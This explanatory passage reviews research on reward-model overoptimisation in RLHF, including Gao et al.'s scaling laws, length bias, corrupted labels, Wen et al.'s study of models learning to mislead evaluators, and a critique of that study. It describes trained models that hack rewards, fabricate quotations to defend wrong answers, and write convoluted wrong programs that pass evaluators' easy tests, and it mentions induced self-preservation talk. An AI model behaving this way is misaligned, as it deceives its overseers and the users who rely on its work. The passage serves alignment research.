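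$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of 1.8, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

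The score starts at zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The table shows a best-of-n curve for the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, with a proxy score of $1.2d$. Proxy scores in the experiments were roughly, but not exactly, linear in $d$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Proxy score | Gold score |
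|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which here means choosing among about 148 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gold score is roughly the same as with four, while the proxy score is four times as high. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines more gently. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice for best-of-n.

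Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it can't be right very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. An answer with proxy score $x$ then has an expected gold score of

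$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

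Overoptimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A larger policy exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one, though the researchers tried only two sizes. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the KL penalty than without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. This qualifies Simplicia's defence of the penalty, because in this setting the penalty limited how far the policy moved without making the movement any safer. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

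One example from the study also shows that the gold score can be wrong. The policy was asked the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. This doesn't count as an error in the experiment, because the gold model defines what is correct. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out mismatches between the labels and what people want, and they give the robot hand as an example.

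### What later work added

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes how these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4 as the second rater, change with distance $d$. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The results are therefore better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that either formula is correct.

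Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on KL divergence, they show that in a simplified model the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance in tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. It predicts that going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%. It also gives developers a reason to stop once the KL divergence reaches about $\log M$, because moving further adds risk and no expected benefit. The second rater is again a reward model, so neither the gain nor the ceiling is guaranteed to reflect correctness.

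### Holding answer length fixed

Length may well bias both the training reward and the second rater. Stiennon and colleagues' policy wrote longer summaries than people did, so they fitted a statistical model that used the ratio of two summaries' lengths and the policies that wrote them to predict which one labellers would prefer. Setting the lengths equal in this model lowered the preference for the larger policy's summaries by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. But summaries had to stay under 48 tokens (words or fragments of words), which left little room for padding.

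Chatbot answers have more room to grow longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three preference datasets: WebGPT (questions with long answers, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, judged by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. The average of those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the part of the reward gain that doesn't come from longer answers.

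| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at fixed length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is somewhat unreliable because few answers after training were as short as those before it. When the researchers used a stronger KL penalty to make the lengths overlap more, the figure rose to 15%, which is still low.

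For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of LLM judges rated the results about as highly as those of ordinary RLHF. The researchers warn that the judges may also favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, but win rates of only 48% and 52%. Training towards a length while staying close to the starting model seems to have changed the answers in other ways too, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

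The fixed-length comparison does not show that 98% of the WebGPT gain was fake, because a longer answer can contain more useful information, and holding length fixed removes that benefit along with the padding. Someone would have to read the extra text to separate the two. On Stack, at least, good results did not depend on longer answers. After the researchers balanced the preference data so that longer answers did not tend to win, the trained policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and still beat ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

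### Swapped and corrupted preferences

The experiments with human data also assume that the recorded comparisons match what people preferred. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice a mismatch. Fifty online participants each chose the better of two AI responses for 20 pairs. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked why they had picked it. On four trials per participant, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice. Participants objected in only 9% of the 200 swaps and justified the swapped response as their own choice in the rest.

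Wu counted only explicit objections, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, so some people probably noticed and kept quiet. The experiment shows that asking raters to explain their recorded choices is a poor way to find errors in the records. It doesn't show that ordinary preference labels are wrong, because the participants made their real choices before the swap.

Wu then measured how much such errors would matter by randomly swapping labels in a public dataset of 160,800 training pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped, a small reward model's accuracy on uncorrupted test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the preferred response on average, shrank much faster. The small model's margin halved with about 16% of labels swapped,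 and a larger model's margin halved with about 33%.

Algebra explains most of the difference. If a share $p$ of raters prefer answer A and a share $s$ of the labels are swapped at random, the recorded share for A is

$$p' = (1-s)p + s(1-p) = s + (1-2s)p$$

With $p$ at 80% and $s$ at 30%, A is preferred in 62% of the records. A is still ahead, as the right digit was in the MNIST experiments, so a reward model that fits the records perfectly loses no accuracy. But under the logistic rule, A's lead falls from $\log(0.80/0.20)$, or 1.39, to $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or 0.49.

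A smaller margin doesn't necessarily hurt the policy, because halving every score shrinks the margin but leaves the ranking unchanged. Wu therefore tried best-of-n sampling with up to 64 answers and scored the selected answers with a second rater, the reward model trained on uncorrupted labels. By that rater's scores, the benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, while the corrupted model's own score kept rising with $n$. That rise alone is weak evidence of a problem, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. Ordinary accuracy would also have exposed the problem at 50% corruption. The range from 10% to 30% is more troubling because a developer watching only accuracy would see little wrong.

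Random swaps are also a mild kind of error. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the small model changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the clearest pairs. The uncorrupted reward model learned from the same dataset, so it inherited any consistent mistakes by the original raters. As a second rater, it could reveal the damage from Wu's swaps but not those earlier mistakes.

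### Bias that comes with better answers

A second rater with sound judgement can still miss a change if it gives only an overall verdict. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to link answer quality with an irrelevant habit, mentioning "AI". When a prompt contained "can you", the policy tended to write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers made a preference pair from the best and worst. In 41% of pairs only the winner mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the loser did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

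Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Its preference labels recorded only which answer won, not the reason, and the reward model trained on them gave a higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of matched pairs. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. The policy's win rate, also judged by GPT-4.1, rose at the same time.

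Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering, because the policy's own outputs shape the data that later trains it. It can happen without the model intending it, though the name suggests scheming. The rising win rate may even have measured overall quality accurately, but it didn't show that every answer now mentioned AI. The researchers knew this because they had counted the word. Using best-of-n sampling, they got similar results for more harmful behaviors, including promoting brands, making sexist claims and expressing a wish for self-preservation.

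Switching to an unbiased rater did not help. In matched pairs, four outside reward models scored answers without "AI" higher. Using those models to select this policy's answers still made the word more common, because the policy's better answers were the ones that contained it. When the researchers made the answers with and without "AI" about equally good, selection no longer made the word more common. Collecting new comparisons during training, which had fixed the Pong agent, suppressed the policy's use of "AI" by the fifth round but also slowed the improvement in quality.

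Hahm and colleagues built the link between habit and quality into the policy and leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. They did find a smaller effect in two models without the built-in link. Training these models against reward models fitted to the biased preferences raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other.

### Errors that both raters share

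The limits of the design follow from a subtraction. Put both scores on the same scale, let $b$ be the error that the two raters share, and let $e_{train}$ and $e_{second}$ be the errors peculiar to each:

$$R_{train} - R_{second} = (R^* + b + e_{train}) - (R^* + b + e_{second}) = e_{train} - e_{second}$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels both true quality and the shared error $b$, so a widening gap is good evidence that training has exploited something specific to the training reward, as in the summarisation study. But a policy that exploits $b$ raises both scores by the same amount, so the gap stays the same.

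An earlier OpenAI project on summaries shows why a second rater should make different mistakes from the first. Stiennon and colleagues report that the project's labellers rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought the summaries were fairly poor. The labellers tended to like summaries copied from the source text, and the model had learned to copy. For the 2020 study, the team trained its labellers more closely and kept checking their judgements. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). This makes it less likely that the labellers made mistakes the researchers would have caught, but both groups could still have made the same mistakes.

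## A human study with known answers

Raters who share a mistake can't find it by checking each other's work, but comparing their judgments with trusted answers, called gold labels, can reveal it. Wen and colleagues chose two tasks that already had gold labels, trained language models on them with RLHF, and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. They presented the study in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

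### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct choice for each question. Wen and colleagues kept that choice and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one of the two and argue for it, but only the pick counted towards correctness.

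For the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run the program on particular inputs and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both kinds of gold label have flaws. Several careful readers can agree on a wrong answer, and a program that passes 33 of 34 tests may be nearly right.

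The starting models had about 7 billion parameters and had learned to imitate existing arguments or reference programs. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with two reward models. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. The task-specific one learned from verdicts on answers and their arguments, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit.

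The researchers did not have enough human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and relied heavily on the results, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest APPS tests for each problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, more strongly than true correctness did (0.49) and almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

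The programming reward thus imitated the evaluators well, but unlike the reward in ordinary RLHF, it was not learned from human judgements. Wen and colleagues had also modelled it on the evaluators' habit of writing easy tests, so it is less surprising that programs from a model trained on it got past the evaluators too.

### The evaluators

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after having them judge ten practice arguments. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. Those who remained were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. They removed some who appeared to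 be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts and others who were careless. This selection probably made the evaluators harder to fool than ordinary crowdworkers.

Readers had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them. An average passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could look up a quotation or find the relevant scene, but not read the whole text. Programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs.

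Evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" did not. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $4 for one with 75% confidence. They earned $2 for "unsure" or for a wrong verdict with 75% confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence.

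These payments encouraged programmers to overstate their confidence. Someone with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. But the payments were the same for both models' outputs, so they can't easily explain a difference between the two.

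The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The researchers assigned questions at random. No evaluator saw the same question twice, because seeing it again might have made the answer easier to judge.

### More approval for wrong outputs

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed. The changes in the table are in percentage points. The false positive rate, for example, rose 24.1 points, from 41.0% to 65.1%, which is more than half of the original rate.

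| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness | −1.8 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Evaluation error before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluation error after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
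| False positive rate after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Evaluation error is the share of all verdicts that disagree with the gold label, including rejections of correct outputs. Random guessing on a two-choice question would be wrong half the time. The readers did only somewhat better than that before the model was trained, and they did worse after it was trained with the task-specific reward model.

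The error rate also makes it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. Approved outputs are either correct or wrong, while errors are either rejected correct outputs or approved wrong ones. Writing $e$ for the error rate and keeping the earlier symbols,

$$a + e = c + 2(1-c)f$$

The term $(1-c)f$ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved. With the general reward model, this share rose by $(9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2$, or 9.3 points. That accounts for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval, leaving 0.1 points for correct answers. If correctness did not change in the programming setting, the whole rise in approval there came from wrong programs.

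With the task-specific reward model, on the same assumption, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers and about five fewer correct ones in every 100 outputs. Greater leniency alone can't explain this, because it would have led them to approve more of both.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, a real improvement could have raised the rate. Suppose evaluators approve 20% of a model's 50 easy-to-spot wrong answers and 60% of its 50 hard-to-spot ones, for a false positive rate of 40%. If training corrects 40 of the easy ones, the rate among the remaining 60 wrong answers rises to 53%, although none of them has become more convincing.

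This restriction makes the comparison especially clean on the reading task. With only two choices, a model that is wrong both times has picked the same wrong answer, so only its argument has changed. Two wrong programs, however, can differ in what they get wrong and how badly.

To get enough of these questions, the researchers drew 200 of the 250 questions in each setting from those that both models got right or both got wrong, balancing the two groups. The other 50 were questions that only one model got right. The researchers then reweighted the results to represent the whole dataset. The false positive rates therefore come from about 100 questions per setting. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of a change in the rate is about 7 points, so rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to sampling luck. The 6-point rise in approval is less certain because its standard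 error is probably at least 4 points.

### Checks for other explanations

To check whether a few unusually gullible evaluators could have produced the result, Wen and colleagues calculated the difference between each person's error rates on the two models' outputs. Error rates rose for 76% of readers with the general reward model, 71% of readers with the task-specific one, and 90% of programmers. Paired t-tests of whether the average difference could plausibly be zero gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programmers' result is borderline and comes from only ten people.

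Programmers don't seem to have put less effort into judging the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The evidence on readers' effort is weaker, because they used the full three minutes for both models and the limit would have hidden any wish to spend longer on one of them.

The researchers also ran a positive control by training the models directly on true quality. The reading model earned a reward only for picking the right choice, and the programming model only for passing every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, which suggests that the reinforcement learning code worked. The false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. But approval rose only slightly or fell, so a developer who judged by approval would have preferred the training that barely improved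 correctness.

On the reading task, the control removed the errors in the reward, but it also gave the model no reason to write a good argument. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure". Part of the difference in false positives may therefore come from removing the pressure to persuade rather than from correcting the reward. Rewarding sound arguments as well as correct picks would have been a stricter comparison, though much more expensive.

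Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since challenged the training setup, partly because the training code cut most stories too short to contain the answer.

### A wrong program that passed its tests

One APPS problem gives a string of letters, underscores and parentheses, with underscores separating the words. The program has to print the length of the longest word outside the parentheses and the number of words inside them. The starting model's program failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed all four of its evaluator's tests. Wen and colleagues report that this convinced the evaluator that the program was fully correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the real tests.

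Tracing the program by hand shows how this can happen. When the program reaches an opening parenthesis, it counts the word directly before the parenthesis as one of the words inside. When it reaches an underscore inside the parentheses, it doesn't count the word that just ended. For the string `_green_blue(one_two)_`, the right output is 5 and 2. The program wrongly counts "blue" and misses "one", so it also prints 5 and 2. For `_green_(one_two)_`, the right output is the same, but no word comes directly before the parenthesis, so the program only misses "one" and prints 5 and 1.

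Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict the tests evaluators will write. A simpler explanation may be enough, since training favoured programs that passed two easy tests and the evaluators also wrote easy tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex branching. In one pair of programs, the starting model had put its main calculation in a short function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model's program for the same problem used nested loops and conditions. Evaluators resorted to writing tests for it, and it passed them all. They approved this program and rejected the starting model's, but it passed only 26.8% of the real tests, compared with 58.3% for the rejected program.

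In that example, the approved program was further from correct than the other one. This is evidence against one possible explanation of the results, that evaluators approved more wrong programs because those programs had become nearly right. The gold label would not show such an improvement, since it gives no credit for passing most of the tests. But Wen and colleagues picked the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't rule out this explanation for the programming results as a whole. A better check would be to compare the average share of real tests passed by the two models' wrong programs.

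### An argument with invented evidence

A question on the reading task asked why a doctor could examine a character called Parks without becoming suspicious. The correct answer was that the people of Parks's planet have almost the same anatomy as humans. Both models chose the other answer, that his disguise was too good, and Wen and colleagues report that both tried to fabricate evidence for it.

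In the starting model's version, the doctor called Parks a fine specimen of a healthy human being, followed by a garbled phrase about his being "a human being at all". An evaluator rejected it because the evidence did not support the answer. The trained model used much the same remark, but in a fluent scene where the doctor patted Parks on the back and told him he had nothing to worry about. The evaluator agreed with this version, commenting that the evidence directly stated how good the disguise was.

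The quotation did not show that there was a disguise, because it never mentions one and a doctor would also find a healthy human body if the correct answer were true. An evaluator could have noticed this without opening the story, and could have exposed an invented quotation by searching the story for it. The model already invented evidence before training, but it presented invented evidence more convincingly afterwards.

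The trained model also argued more consistently. The starting model sometimes defended one choice and then ended up supporting the other, which evaluators noticed. Other arguments after training used real quotations that did not support the answer, or moved from a true statement to a false conclusion in steps that looked logical. An evaluator with three minutes would probably find these harder to catch than an invented quotation, because looking up a real quotation would only confirm that it was in the story.

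### Would developers notice?

Wen and colleagues argue that developers who spot-check a few examples can be misled in the same way as the evaluators, and say the same is true of themselves and their readers.

The study's results show how such a spot check could go wrong. Suppose a developer reads 40 answers from before training with the general reward model and 40 from after, half of them wrong each time, and makes mistakes at the same rate as the evaluators. The developer would catch about 11 of the 20 wrong answers from before training and six of the 20 from after. The developer would still know that the model made mistakes, but would wrongly conclude that training had reduced them.

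The experiment did not test whether developers would make mistakes at that rate. Wen and colleagues measured hired evaluators with short time limits, and they acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability. A developer can spend an hour on a story, run all 34 tests, or ask a colleague who knows the subject. The QuALITY gold labels are evidence that people with enough time can answer these questions, although those readers were not shown a persuasive argument for the wrong choice.

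The claim is therefore well supported for people who read quickly and don't know the answers, but untested for slower checks. It is most worrying for tasks where a slower check would take days or where nobody knows the right answer. An automatic check might help, but Wen and colleagues tried a probe of the model's internal activations, and it did little better than chance on their trained models.

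### Other measurements of rater error

The comparison of arguments does not show which features mislead people. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had earlier tested one feature that might, an assertive tone. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or with caution, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the outputs. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

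Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

An earlier test by Hosking and colleagues suggests that a general impression of an answer can also affect judgements of fact. They sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant doesn't make an answer's statements false, and the instructions told the crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They still marked these answers as having more factual errors.

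Because the researchers controlled the tone directly, their experiment provides better evidence that a particular feature causes errors than Wen and colleagues' examples do. But the gold labels are weaker, since the researchers supplied them and admit that they were not strictly unbiased. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether training exploits the weakness. Hosking and colleagues did find that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

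A more recent experiment varied the explanation that came with an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of approved answers that are actually wrong. In the earlier symbols, this is

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-c)f}{c\,s + (1-c)f}$$

False trust depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on the evaluators. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 60%, false trust is 46% if half the AI's answers are correct and 18% if 80% are. The experiment held the AI's accuracy at 50%, so accuracy could not cause differences between the types of explanation.

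People approved more answers when they saw a reasoning trace or an explanation written afterwards. Explanations that argued only in favour of the answer led to very high false trust. When people saw points for and against the answer, false trust was lowest and the share of answers they approved was closest to the 50% that were correct.

The arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task were one-sided, so asking models to include the case against their answers might have reduced the evaluators' mistakes. This safeguard might weaken if developers then trained the model on human approval, because the model could learn to raise only weak objections to its own answers.

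Readers can also miss a real warning. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers rated the accuracy of false statements on a five-point scale before and after reading a language model's response. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convince them that the statements were inaccurate.

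## Confounds found when the study was re-run

Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. How far that finding applies elsewhere depends on whether the training resembled ordinary RLHF. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training for the reading task did not. They posted the critique on LessWrong in December 2025, and the ICLR 2026 blog track published a version.

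The three wanted to extend the study by using AI feedback in place of human feedback, not to check it. They began by running the published code on the reading task with the general reward model. In their first results, as in the original ones, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

### Models that always gave the same letter

Chandna and colleagues then found that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The remaining outputs were the other letter or answers that the software could not read. The same pattern appeared in run after run. It was also present in the checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) that Wen and colleagues had released from before reinforcement learning, which answered B to 88.5% of the questions. Wen and colleagues had not known about this.

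Accuracy alone would not have revealed the habit. If A and B are each correct half the time, a model that always answers B scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. More generally, a model that answers B to a share $b$ of such questions can be right on at most

$$1 - \left|b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

of them, because the surplus of Bs must fall on questions where A is correct. The limit is 61.5% for the released checkpoint and 52% for a model that gives one letter 98% of the time. Such a model could not have scored well however much it had understood.

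### Stories cut to 482 tokens

The one-letter answers led Chandna and colleagues to read the training code closely. They found that it cut off every story after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2, the model Wen and colleagues trained on this task, can take in at most 4,096 tokens at once, but that limit would have allowed about eight times as much text.

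To estimate how many questions the policy could still answer, Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full story, the cut version, the question and both choices. GPT-4o first wrote an argument for one choice using the full story, then judged whether the cut version was enough to answer the question unambiguously. It found the cut version insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the held-out validation questions.

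In an initial check, GPT-4o picked the correct choice 95% and 92% of the time on the two sets. Nobody checked its judgements of whether the evidence was sufficient in the same way, but they are plausible. It found enough evidence for 11% to 14% of the questions, which is close to the 10% or so expected in the first 482 tokens of a 5,000-token story if the evidence for each question were at a random point.

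The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both scored the policy's output using only the question, the two choices and the argument, without any of the story. The task-specific model had also been trained on human verdicts without the accompanying stories, so it could learn what correct arguments tend to sound like but could not check a claim against the text.

The policy therefore incurred no penalty for inventing a quotation, as long as it sounded right. It also had an incentive to invent quotations, because it could hardly quote a scene it had never seen. This is consistent with the fabricated evidence that Wen and colleagues found in the trained model's arguments.

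### How far accuracy could rise

The missing text also limited how much correctness could improve. Suppose a share $u$ of the questions cannot be answered from the text provided, and the model gets a share $g$ of those right anyway. Even if it answers every other question correctly, its accuracy is at most

$$(1-u) + u\,g$$

With pure guessing, $g$ is one half, and the ceiling is 55.7% for the training questions and 56.8% for the validation questions. Wen and colleagues' model started at about 52%, so its accuracy could rise by only 4 or 5 points. The standard error of an accuracy measured on 250 questions is about 3 points, so even a model that reached the ceiling might have looked no better than before. The flat accuracy on the reading task is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF does when a model can find the right answer.

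The ceiling is an estimate, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the choices even when the text doesn't contain it. If this let a model get 60% of the unanswerable questions right, the ceiling would be about 65%.

The truncated stories confound the comparison between this training and the ordinary RLHF it was supposed to represent. In ordinary RLHF, a policy can often earn reward by being right. Here the policy usually could not find out what was right, and the reward model could identify a right answer only by how the argument sounded. The truncation does not cast doubt on the evaluators' verdicts, because they had access to the whole story. It also does not explain the rise in false positives by itself, because the policy received the same truncated text before and after training.

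### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could take in more text, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a later and slightly larger model also from Meta.

They also changed the prompts. They now instructed the policy to reason first and choose at the end, instead of naming its choice first and then defending it. They rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble one from earlier research on debates between AI systems. Both new prompts explained that software marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, and they instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match. Finally, the researchers adjusted several training settings by hand, including the KL penalty.

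Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training reward rose with it. The policy also gave the two letters about equally often. An accuracy of 72% is well above the most that guessing could achieve on the cut stories, so the policy was probably using text that the original code had removed.

An appendix to the same work describes the training curve as rising from 36% to 70%. The lower starting figure probably reflects unfinished answers, because early in training the policy sometimes ran out of space while reasoning and never made a choice. Part of the rise would then come from learning to finish, but a model that guessed and finished every answer would score only 50%.

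### Cutting the stories again

Since several things had changed at once, the improvement might have come from the newer model or the new prompts. Chandna and colleagues tested this with an ablation, a run that changes one part of a set-up to isolate its effect. They kept the new model and prompts, cut the policy's stories again and hid the story from the reward model. Together with the earlier runs, this fills three of four possible combinations:

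| | Cut stories, none for the reward model | Full stories for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Accuracy went from about 52% to about 50% | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stayed close to chance | Accuracy went from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that the stories made a difference of about 20 points. But accuracy did not fall in the ablation as it had with Llama 2, and Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking was already absent. They still write in their summary that the original reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text. The ablation does not support this, because if the missing text were the whole cause, removing it again should have brought the reward hacking back. By their account, the older model or the original prompts must also have contributed.

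Whether the ablation showed reward hacking depends on the definition. For the ablation, Chandna and colleagues required the training reward to rise while accuracy fell. In the broader sense used so far, accuracy need only fail to rise. The ablation would meet that definition, because the training reward apparently rose there too while accuracy barely moved. It would then support their summary much better, since the problem would have come back with the cut stories and gone away with the full ones. The broader sense is also closer to what Wen and colleagues claimed, since their main point was that correctness had failed to improve.

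Chandna and colleagues argue that an ablation testing the new model and the new prompts separately would at best have shown why the original result is fragile. If the change of model was responsible, the result may not carry over to other models. If the change of prompts was responsible, the result may not hold when the prompts are made slightly more realistic. This is a fair criticism of any broad claim based on the original experiment, but without the ablation, the re-run can't show which change was responsible.

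The quotation check is one possible confound. Inventing evidence earns less reward if the reward model is told which quotations are false, even when it isn't given the story. Chandna and colleagues do not report a run without the check.

The empty cell in the table would be the most informative one to fill. The average full story is too long for Llama 2's context window, but an experimenter could use excerpts of up to about 3,500 tokens and keep only the questions that each excerpt answers. Chandna and colleagues think it very unlikely that Llama 2 would have kept hacking the reward to the same extent when it had so much to gain from answering truthfully. This guess is reasonable, but it assumes that the general reward model would have scored truthful answers higher than persuasive ones.

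### One setting out of three

The re-run covered only the reading task with the general reward model. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the team could do only one run at a time. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, because it was never given the stories either. This seems likely, but they did not test it.

They also hired no human evaluators, so they compared the training reward with true quality but did not measure human approval. They reason that a model must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, and that the corrected model no longer exploited its reward model. But a model can become more accurate and also argue more persuasively when it is wrong. The corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how often people would have believed those wrong answers.

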